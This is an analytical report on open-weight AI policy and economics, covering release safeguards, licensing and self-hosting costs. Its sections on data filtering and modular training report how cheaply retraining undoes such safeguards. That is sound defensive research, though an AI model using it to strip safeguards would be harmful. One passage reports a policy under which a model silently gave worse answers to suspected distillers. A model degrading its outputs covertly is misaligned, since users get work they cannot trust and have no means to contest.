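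Resistance to 10,000 steps of retraining is weaker protection than it sounds, because that much retraining can be cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in chip time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also thought that getting the text was the likely obstacle. The collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

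Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on a different kind of AI, models that learn from protein sequences. These models help design medicines, and developers usually publish their weights. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. At predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered model improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one from the smallest size to the largest. However, most of the effect came from a single family of viruses, so the filter protected unevenly.

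The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. The cost of recovering the lost performance rose with model size, from almost nothing to at most about $80 for the largest. The researchers already had the sequences they had removed, so getting the data was no obstacle. Filtering is therefore a poor safeguard when the missing material is easy to find, though it works better when the knowledge is scarce or secret.

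Another approach is to make the model worse at the unwanted subject during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, then interrupted training every 50 steps and used some of those documents to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. At about one billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, while a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to 20-fold in their largest.

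That is a large relative gain, but from a small base. The largest model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and about 0.01% as much text was enough to undo the safeguard. (This figure can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because one study measured prediction errors and the other measured answers to test questions.) The model also got somewhat worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine.

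Filtering and suppression withhold sensitive knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, GRAM, meant to produce both a full model and a restricted one from a single training run. GRAM adds a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared part of the network does so only some of the time, so knowledge of viruses collects mostly in the module. The developer can delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it in a version for approved laboratories.

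They tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as never training on the subject, with little effect on the model's other knowledge, and one training run replaced five runs on filtered data. When half of the training text had no subject labels, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did. On the deleted subjects, the GRAM model performed as well as a normal model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through. This may be GRAM's most useful result, because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

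GRAM matched filtering at every size up to 5 billion weights. But the attack in these tests used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, so the tests don't show that GRAM resists a determined attacker. Anthropic's summary of the research, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too closely tied to ordinary science to separate.

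GRAM has to be part of training from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar method for existing models. The developer would move hazardous knowledge into newly added parts of the model, then remove those parts before public release.

For Birch, these results justify trying a filtered or modular version and repeating the biology test, but not assuming that the new version will pass. The developer should attack that version with at least a few thousand dollars' worth of computing and the best text its biologists can find, because a serious attacker could afford the same. If the score climbs back to 75, the safeguard provides very little protection.

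### What to publish, and under which licence

A developer can publish the weights alone or add the training code, test results and an account of the training data. Each addition lets outsiders check more. The best-known definition of open-source AI, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires a full account of the training data but not the data itself.

Almost no developer meets that standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. The ten points Mozilla prints beside this result come from the OSI's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data. Inkling, the first open model from the American AI company Thinking Machines, is typical. It has 975 billion weights and a very permissive licence, but Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in its account of the training data.

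Unless a developer discloses how it filtered its training data, outsiders can't confirm that it removed what it claims to have removed. But full disclosure also creates a safety risk. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed, because releasing them would make it easier to train the removed knowledge back into the models.

The licence then determines what people may legally do with the weights.

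| Type of licence | Can users sell products built on it? | Can they publish altered versions? | Does it ban particular uses? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive (Apache 2.0, MIT) | Yes | Yes, if they keep the notices | No | Inkling |
| Company licence | Yes, but the largest firms need permission | Yes, on the company's terms | Yes | Meta's Llama 3 |
| Responsible-use licence | Yes | Yes, if they pass on the same bans | Yes | BLOOM |
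| Research licence | No | Sometimes, for research | Yes, commercial use | Meta's first LLaMA |

Only the permissive type meets the OSI's definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. It also spreads the most control. A clinic with a model under Apache 2.0 can adapt it, sell the result or move it to any host, and the developer can't withdraw those rights while the clinic keeps to the terms. Llama 3's licence requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which doesn't affect clinics but does restrict the few firms big enough to compete with Meta.

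Banning harmful uses in a licence does little to prevent serious misuse, because the prospect of breaching a contract won't deter somebody planning an attack. People who upload altered copies also tend to drop the bans, as Tse and colleagues point out. The bans work better on companies with lawyers and a reputation, for example to stop an insurer from using a model in ways its developer considers unfair. A developer who mainly worries about weapons should focus on the model and how it is released, and choose the licence for other reasons. Users need to read the licence for each version, since the terms of recent Chinese releases differ, as EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) notes.

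### Releasing in stages and watching what follows

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of worries about dual use. Approved security companies first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety tests. Thinking Machines also commits to staged releases, and to helping defenders prepare, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. When the company published Inkling in July 2026, it held back the weights of a smaller version until testing was complete, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

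Staging a release is valuable because the developer can reverse every stage before the last. It helps only if the developer is prepared to stop, so the developer should write down beforehand which findings would halt the release and who can order the halt. For Birch, the developer might host the full model on its own servers and give biosecurity laboratories access for three months. It would publish the weights only if the laboratories agreed that the filtered version gave a beginner no important help. Sending the weights to approved users is riskier than hosting the model for them, because the weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did.

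Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see who uses the model or how. It can still look for indirect signs, such as altered copies on public websites, attempts to misuse its own hosted version, and reports from other companies. It can also hide marks in the weights that help trace a copy, though a determined person can remove them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a dangerous version, but people who have already downloaded it will still have their copies.

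If evidence later shows that the release was a mistake, the developer can only warn the authorities and the people who would have to defend against the harm. A developer planning a risky release should therefore know in advance whom it would warn.

Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful alterations to a released model as an open question. Under the guidance for the European Union's AI Act, a company that changes a model significantly can take on the legal duties of its provider. Until courts or lawmakers settle who is responsible, a developer's own directors are often the only people who can be held accountable for a release, so a release should require their approval.

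### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, press reports suggested that some American officials wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 a group of companies answered with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft said that more than 270 organisations had signed by August 3.

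The signatories argue that open weights let many organisations build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, so developers, cloud companies and chip makers all have to compete. Customers can also keep their data and avoid depending on one provider. The signatories acknowledge that nobody controls weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as strong as the advanced AI attackers already use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few closed companies can. They compare this with open-source software, which has often proved more secure than software whose code is secret.

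Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and he opposes a ban. He disagrees about safety because developers can't withdraw weights once they are released or monitor their use, and because he thinks attackers are at least as likely as defenders to gain more.

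Biology worries him most. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker models exempt. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and on industrial-scale distillation.

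Both sides have money at stake, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, several other signatories publish open models or build on them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The letter is convincing on competition, because open models are much cheaper and many hosts can offer the same model. Amodei largely concedes the point.

The software comparison is weaker. A programmer who finds a flaw in public code can write a correction, and users have good reason to install it. But if a model can provide instructions for making a biological virus more dangerous, the information itself is the problem, and people who want it won't install a version without it. The comparison is more reasonable for hacking, though neither document gives evidence that defenders would repair their systems before attackers got in.

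Research on durable safeguards partly supports each side. The letter's claim that openness helps outsiders improve safety looks right. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published the *Deep Ignorance* models for others to study, and the test that undid filtering for $80 used an openly published design. But the outsiders' findings favour Amodei, since every safeguard they tested either failed or would be cheap to attack once somebody had the right data. He reasonably calls modular training promising, though the largest models tested so far are about 200 times smaller than Inkling.

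Amodei expects too much of pre-release tests when he wants them to settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. A test can show what a model can do, but somebody still has to judge how fast hospitals would respond and whether DNA suppliers would notice a suspicious order. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, because one untested release anywhere reaches everyone.

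The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for most misuse, such as fraud, because a regulator can respond after some has occurred. In a pandemic, that response would come too late, as would Zuckerberg's change of strategy. Nothing in either document would prevent the release of Alder. Given current safeguards, Amodei has the better argument about Birch. Its developer should host the model for approved researchers and keep the weights private until a version without the dangerous knowledge withstands a serious attack, or until better open models make the question irrelevant.

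### Bans, conditions and US policy

A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do little about the dangers in this dispute. As Amodei points out, people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, and they could still download the files. The ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. Chinese developers dominate American companies' spending on open models, so the ban would also take away most of what these customers now choose, and companies already running Chinese models would have to replace them.

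Other proposals would restrict release according to the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers, with developers allowed to publish more as they demonstrate safety. CFG, a European think tank, wants stricter conditions for more advanced models and expects that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. These schemes match restrictions to the actual risk better than a ban by country does. But, as with voluntary caution, a developer in a country without such rules can still publish an equivalent model. The schemes also give whoever sets the tiers power over which open models exist, and large companies will find the paperwork easier than universities will.

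At the start of December 2026, the United States had not banned open weights. Mozilla wrote that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". In August, the White House also exempted open models from its voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the exemption covers American open-weight models, and that officials may still ask to review one later if its abilities increase sharply.

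Exempting open models from review makes sense while they trail closed ones, because their marginal risk is then usually low. But openness is the wrong criterion, because only a closed model's developer can correct a mistake after release. If an American developer built Birch, it could publish the weights without any review, while a closed model of the same strength might be reviewed.

US policy is also unsettled. The White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In late September it announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence", which the vice president presented as cooperation with AI companies instead of regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government still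 hadn't published the review framework in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists the range of models the framework covers as an open question.

On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A company that builds on an open model, Chinese or American, would be wise to keep its own copy of the weights and licence, and to test a replacement from another country before it needs one.

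## Paying for open models and keeping them competitive

A company that keeps its own copy of an open model can run it for years, but the copy doesn't improve. Somebody has to pay to train the next model, then release it to people who don't have to pay its developer. Open models accounted for only about 4% of AI revenue by Mozilla's count in July 2026, and some of that goes to hosting companies that paid nothing towards training.

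### Who pays, and for how long

| Who pays | What they gain | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Customers for the machines that every copy needs | Larger profits from serving closed developers |
| Developers that sell a hosted version | Fees from people who don't want to run the model themselves | Other hosts charging less for the same model |
| Companies behind the leaders | Users, outside developers and pressure on rivals' prices | Catching up, or giving up |
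| Donors and public bodies | A model that no market would supply | The end of a grant or a change of priorities |
| Members of a shared research fund | Work that none of them could afford alone | Members leaving the bill to each other |

When one product becomes cheaper, people buy more of whatever they need to use with it. Free models therefore help Nvidia, which publishes some itself, because people need chips to run them. This is probably the most durable commercial motive for supporting open models, but it doesn't commit any company to them. Amazon and Google both offer Meta's largest open model to their cloud customers, but they also rent compute to Anthropic, whose models are closed.

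Selling a hosted version is harder. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model that costs $0.08 per million tokens to run. At $0.13, the average price of open models in Menlo's data, the developer makes $0.05 per million tokens and has to sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. At $0.70, the average price of closed models, it would have to sell about 161 trillion. But the developer of an open model can't charge $0.70 for long, because another host can run the same weights without having paid for training and make a profit at $0.09.

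A developer can earn money for a while by selling access before it publishes the weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, had scored Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 27, when Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The weights were out by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A licence that charges large commercial users can bring in money for longer, though it gives those users less freedom.

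DeepSeek tried a simpler remedy on August 16, 2026, when it raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first list-price rise for an open model. Over the previous 45 months, the price of the cheapest model with about GPT-4's ability had fallen by a factor of roughly 60. DeepSeek had overtaken Google in requests on OpenRouter less than two weeks before the rise, so the old prices may have been partly a way to win customers. A chip shortage could also explain the rise. Customers can switch to a cheaper host of the same open model if they can find one, which limits how much of its costs DeepSeek can recover.

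Donors and public bodies can fund open models that don't have to earn anything. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Neither project needs to match the best chatbot to be worth its cost. But a donor who wanted to keep an open model at the frontier would have to pay for each new generation.

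### Meta's pause and return

Meta's example shows how long others can rely on a company trying to catch up to keep publishing open models. Meta began publishing its Llama models in February 2023. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Llama gave Meta influence over other developers' work, even as rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta cited safety as the reason. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model in a year and led on some medical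 and multimodal tests but was weaker at coding and agent tasks.

Other developers lost a strong model as a result. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open model that Moonshot released twelve days later, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but Muse Spark would probably have been one of the best open models available that spring if it had been open.

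Meta changed course on August 10, when it opened the small Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. It published them more than nine weeks later, on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, confirms that this is the August version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the licence has "limited commercial terms" and lets "many developers" use the model for free, which suggests that others have to pay or ask permission. The model was no longer Meta's best when it was released, because Meta had introduced its stronger Muse Wonder models three days earlier.

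Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors. This fits the catching-up motive. The safety explanation is less convincing, because people with the weights can remove extra safety training, and Meta must have known this in April too. Meta reversed its policy within about four months and could do so again if one of its models took the lead, so a business that builds on Muse Spark Open can't count on receiving a successor.

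### How far behind open models are

Open models spread less power if closed models are far more capable. The usual measure of this gap is the open–closed lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open model matching it.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. This standard is generous, because the open model needs to score higher in only 5% of repeated calculations on resampled test scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

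Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It fitted trends to the models' time horizons, using data from METR, an independent group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. Mozilla's chief technology officer told TIME that the report is partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the estimate is close to Epoch's, which came from a different method.

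CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months before it. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested hacking and placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more recent studies, one of hacking and one of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos.

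| What the testers measured | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter standard | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI |
| Hacking by GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | Epoch AI |

Four months is therefore near the bottom of the range. It may also be too low because, as Epoch warns, open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't practise on.

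A change in Artificial Analysis's index suggests how much this matters. On September 1 Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader. On October 27 Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests, so that 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap had grown from three points to 12, although the models had not changed.

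The new index also gives more weight to scientific work, so secret questions may explain only part of the difference. On one set of research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. But Kimi scored higher than any other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, so a company that uses Kimi for similar work may not be behind at all.

Publishing Kimi's weights made a large difference to the quality of the models people could download. On October 27, the best downloadable models scored only 32, less than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The leading closed models then improved again, and in November Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65, which was 19 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

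Benchmark scores also don't measure everything customers pay for. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are usually more robust than open models with similar scores, especially for office workers who keep bringing them new problems. That would help explain why companies still pay several times more for closed models.

### What a constant lag can hide

A lag of four months sounds the same from one year to the next, but it matters more when AI is improving faster. Suppose the length of task that closed models can do doubles every D months, and open models reach each level L months later. The closed models double L/D times in that interval, so

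closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so L/D is 0.8 and closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With the same lag, closed models can do tasks 2.33 times as long. If the best closed model can do a task that takes a person 24 hours, the open model can do one that takes almost 14 hours with Mozilla's doubling time and just over 10 hours with METR's.

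| Lag | Ratio if ability doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| 4.4 months | 1.74 | 2.33 |
| 6 months | 2.13 | 3.17 |
| 7 months | 2.42 | 3.85 |

The lag may not stay constant. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. If closed models' task length instead doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would slowly widen. These doubling times come from different periods and partly different tasks, so they can't show whether the gap is narrowing or widening. But they make Mozilla's claim that open models have "caught up" look premature.

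These figures leave out models that a lab uses only internally. Epoch notes that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. If a lab used a model for three months before releasing it, its researchers would be 7.4 months ahead of people using open models. At the faster pace, they could give their model tasks about 4.2 times as long as open-model users could. This lead matters for power because the lab can use it to build its next model sooner.

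### Distillation

A developer can keep up with a stronger model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. The developer collects a large number of questions, has the stronger model (the teacher) answer them, discards answers that fail a check, and trains another model (the student) to produce the rest. API customers usually see only the teacher's text, but a developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word, which carries more information.

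The teacher's answers can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, would cost $20,000. Distillation saves a developer much of the work of finding out how to make a capable model, but the developer still has to pay for the student's initial training on trillions of words.

Nolan reports that Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, which is uncontroversial because Meta owns both. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use, as Moonshot has been accused of doing for Kimi K3. Such accusations are difficult for outsiders to judge. Similar writing is weak evidence, because any model trained on a web full of AI-written text may sound like the competitor's model. Records of accounts sending that model millions of systematic questions would be better evidence, but only the competitor has them.

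Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Anthropic has also acted alone, most recently with new countermeasures in October 2026. Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an earlier policy let Anthropic silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected to the undisclosed changes in the model's behaviour.

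These countermeasures against distillation can easily affect innocent customers, because a university testing a model also sends thousands of systematic questions, as distillers do. Suppose 10 of 10,000 heavy users are distilling, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100 innocent customers. They can appeal if the company blocks them openly, but if it secretly gives them worse answers, they may publish false results about the model.

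Zuckerberg defends distillation as ordinary learning. eWeek quotes his principle that people can "learn from anything you can observe", and he wants American policy to make distillation easier. The principle suits Meta, which is trying to catch up. But the closed labs can't easily reject it, since they trained their own models on books and websites, mostly without the authors' permission.

Their better argument is that fewer investors will pay for expensive research if a competitor can copy the results within months. There is little sign of this yet. Closed models still take nearly all the revenue, and OpenAI is roughly tripling its compute budget. For now, distillation seems to do more to check the leading labs than to harm their investment. But it can't put open models ahead of the leaders, and nobody outside a lab can distil a model that the lab hasn't released.

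### Chinese developers and American chips

Chinese companies made the strongest open models in Artificial Analysis's October results (Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM), so the supply of new ones depends on those companies' money and chips.

Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding difficulties before others do, possibly as early as late 2026. The effect on their models would appear only three to nine months later, so customers would get earlier warning from price rises, stricter licences and longer delays before weights are released.

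Chips are the more immediate problem. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, but Chinese labs could still rent them in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

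The lag formula gives a rough idea of what such a delay would mean. Suppose a new Moonshot model arrives 4.4 months behind the closed leaders, and the length of the tasks those leaders can do doubles every 3.6 months. On release day, the closed models can do tasks 2.33 times as long. If nobody publishes a better open model in the meantime, the ratio reaches about 7 after six months and more than 23 after twelve. The real gap would almost certainly be smaller, since Moonshot also publishes updates between major releases and other developers would release open models that narrow it. But most of the developers likely to do so are Chinese companies that may face the same rule.

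The rule could therefore slow open models more than a ban on downloading them would. American developers such as Meta and Thinking Machines could still publish models, and would face less competition if Chinese labs fell behind. But they would also have less reason to publish, because part of Zuckerberg's case for opening Meta's models is the need to match free Chinese ones.

### A shared research fund

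Konwinski proposes a "research commons" as an alternative that depends less on any one company's strategy. Scientists from different institutions could work there at the frontier without joining a closed lab. It would need frontier-scale compute, access to the best models and a permanent support staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it together. Konwinski announced the plan after a meeting called Open Frontier, whose participants resolved to build it.

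Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which could have become a closed system run by telecom and computing companies. It stayed open because particular people, such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, designed common protocols that anyone could build on. The comparison supports his point that openness was a choice, but it's less helpful on cost. A protocol is cheap to copy once it's written, whereas developers have to pay for each new frontier model, and he puts the full cost of one in the billions of dollars.

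If a model cost $2 billion, a commons with a hundred members would need $20 million from each, and would have to raise the money again for the next model. Each member would also be tempted to let the others pay, since it could download the model anyway. The commons could reduce that temptation by giving contributors something that doesn't come with the weights, such as time on its machines or a vote on what it trains.

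Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the largest labs' budgets. He thinks scarcity could push its researchers towards new model designs, safety techniques and tests that richer labs overlook. This is a more realistic goal than a frontier model every six months. A method that halved the cost of training would help every open developer, and members wouldn't have to pay for it again each time a closed lab released something better. (Members could contribute time on their own computers as well as money, but joining up distant machines for one training run is a separate technical problem.)

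If the proposed commons needs access to the best closed models, the companies it is supposed to counterbalance can refuse to provide it, or forbid its researchers to train on those models' answers. Konwinski thinks openness should have limits, but doesn't explain who would decide whether a dangerous model's weights stay private. Contributors should agree on that, and on how to divide the compute, before they put in any money.

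## Running an open model on your own hardware

An organisation that wants to run an open model itself has to choose one, get a suitable machine and keep both working, and many projects stall at this stage.

Suppose a network of 100 clinics wants AI to draft a letter or summary after every appointment. Each clinic has ten doctors who each see 25 patients a day, and the model reads about 3,000 tokens of notes and writes 500 for each draft. In a month of 21 working days, one clinic needs about 18 million tokens and the whole network needs about 1.8 billion.

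### Choosing a model

The clinics should start by building a test set of real examples, with a standard for judging the answers. Two doctors could take 200 past appointments, remove the patients' names, and list the facts each letter must include and the mistakes that would be dangerous, such as a wrong dose. They should set the pass mark before seeing any model's answers.

A test of this size gives only a rough ranking. If a model gets 90% of the letters right, its true rate is probably between 86% and 94%, so another model that scores 92% may be no better. The test would also probably miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 letters, even though the network would produce about 525 such mistakes a month. Doctors therefore have to keep checking the drafts, whichever model the clinics choose.

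The best choice is usually the smallest model that passes the test and has a suitable licence, because larger models need more expensive machines. But smaller models are less capable. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored 23 points below. Drafting letters may not require that extra ability, and the clinics can find out by giving the same test to the closed model they use now.

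Many models can also reason at length before they answer, which is expensive. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that this hidden reasoning made up 94.7% of the cost of the median run. It helped most with mathematics and programming, and much less with questions that mainly required recall. The clinics should first try the test with reasoning switched off.

### Fitting the model into memory

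A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights fit into its own memory. The space they need is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 30 billion weights needs 60 GB. Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model needs 15 GB.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
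|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

A four-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a sixteen-bit weight. The software rounds each weight to the nearest of those 16 values, and stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights to fit the values to that group. Rounding can make the model worse, by an amount that varies from task to task. Published scores may be for the original model, so the clinics should test the quantised version they intend to use.

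The bottom row is Kimi K3, which Moonshot already publishes at 4 bits. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, says the model needs about 1.56 TB in practice. It fits on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Vast.ai, another rental company. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses most of the weights to 2.5 bits so that the model fits on eight older H200 chips. The weights then take roughly 875 GB, but such coarse rounding makes a fresh test even more important.

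The machine also needs working memory for the text it is handling. Suppose a 30-billion-weight model needs 0.1 MB for each token. One draft of 3,500 tokens then takes 0.35 GB, and 20 drafts at once take 7 GB. Together, the weights and drafts take 22 GB if the weights are 4-bit, which fits on a 32 GB gaming card, or 67 GB if they are 16-bit, which needs a card with much more memory. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, a guide for small firms, found that doubling the length of the text roughly halved the speed and doubled the electricity used per token.

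Fewer bits can also make a model faster, because the chip has less data to move. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026), going from 16 bits to 8 raised peak speed by 31% for one model and by 69% and 74% for two others, which use only some of their weights for each token. The first model got slower on an older chip without built-in support for 8-bit numbers, so it helps to check before buying a chip that it supports the planned format.

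A busy service may need several copies of the model. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) calculates the number by dividing the tokens users need each second by the tokens one copy can serve each second. The clinics should base this calculation on demand in their busiest hour, since doctors tend to finish their appointments at similar times.

### The break-even volume

Owning a machine costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, while an API charges for each token. The volume at which the two cost the same is

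millions of tokens per month = monthly fixed cost ÷ saving per million tokens

If a machine costs $20,000 a month and saves $2 on every million tokens, it has to handle 10 billion tokens a month to pay for itself. The clinics need less than a fifth of that.

Wani and his co-authors work for Lenovo, which sells servers. They estimate that a server with eight B300 chips costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $16,900 a month, and adding part of an engineer's time could easily bring it to $20,000. This fixed cost already includes electricity, so the clinics save the full price of the tokens they no longer buy.

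| What the $16,900 server replaces | Price per million tokens | Break-even in tokens per month |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B from a host | $3.60 | 4.7 billion |
| Average closed model in Menlo's data | $0.70 | 24 billion |
| Gemma 4 31B from a host | $0.37 | 46 billion |
| Average open model in Menlo's data | $0.13 | 130 billion |

Comparing the server with a closed model is therefore misleading if a host offers the same open model for less. The server can handle about 87 billion tokens a month at full speed when it runs Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It would have to be busy more than half the time, day and night, to be cheaper than a host that charges $0.37, and it could never be cheaper than one that charges $0.13.

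The Qwen row looks much better for ownership, but the hosted price behind it may not last. Wani and colleagues list the same $3.60 for Qwen3.6-27B, which is smaller than Gemma 4 31B and costs slightly less to run on their server. That price is nearly ten times Gemma's, so it has little to do with the cost of running the model, and any other host can undercut it. Anyone considering a million-dollar server would do well to get a few more hosting quotes first.

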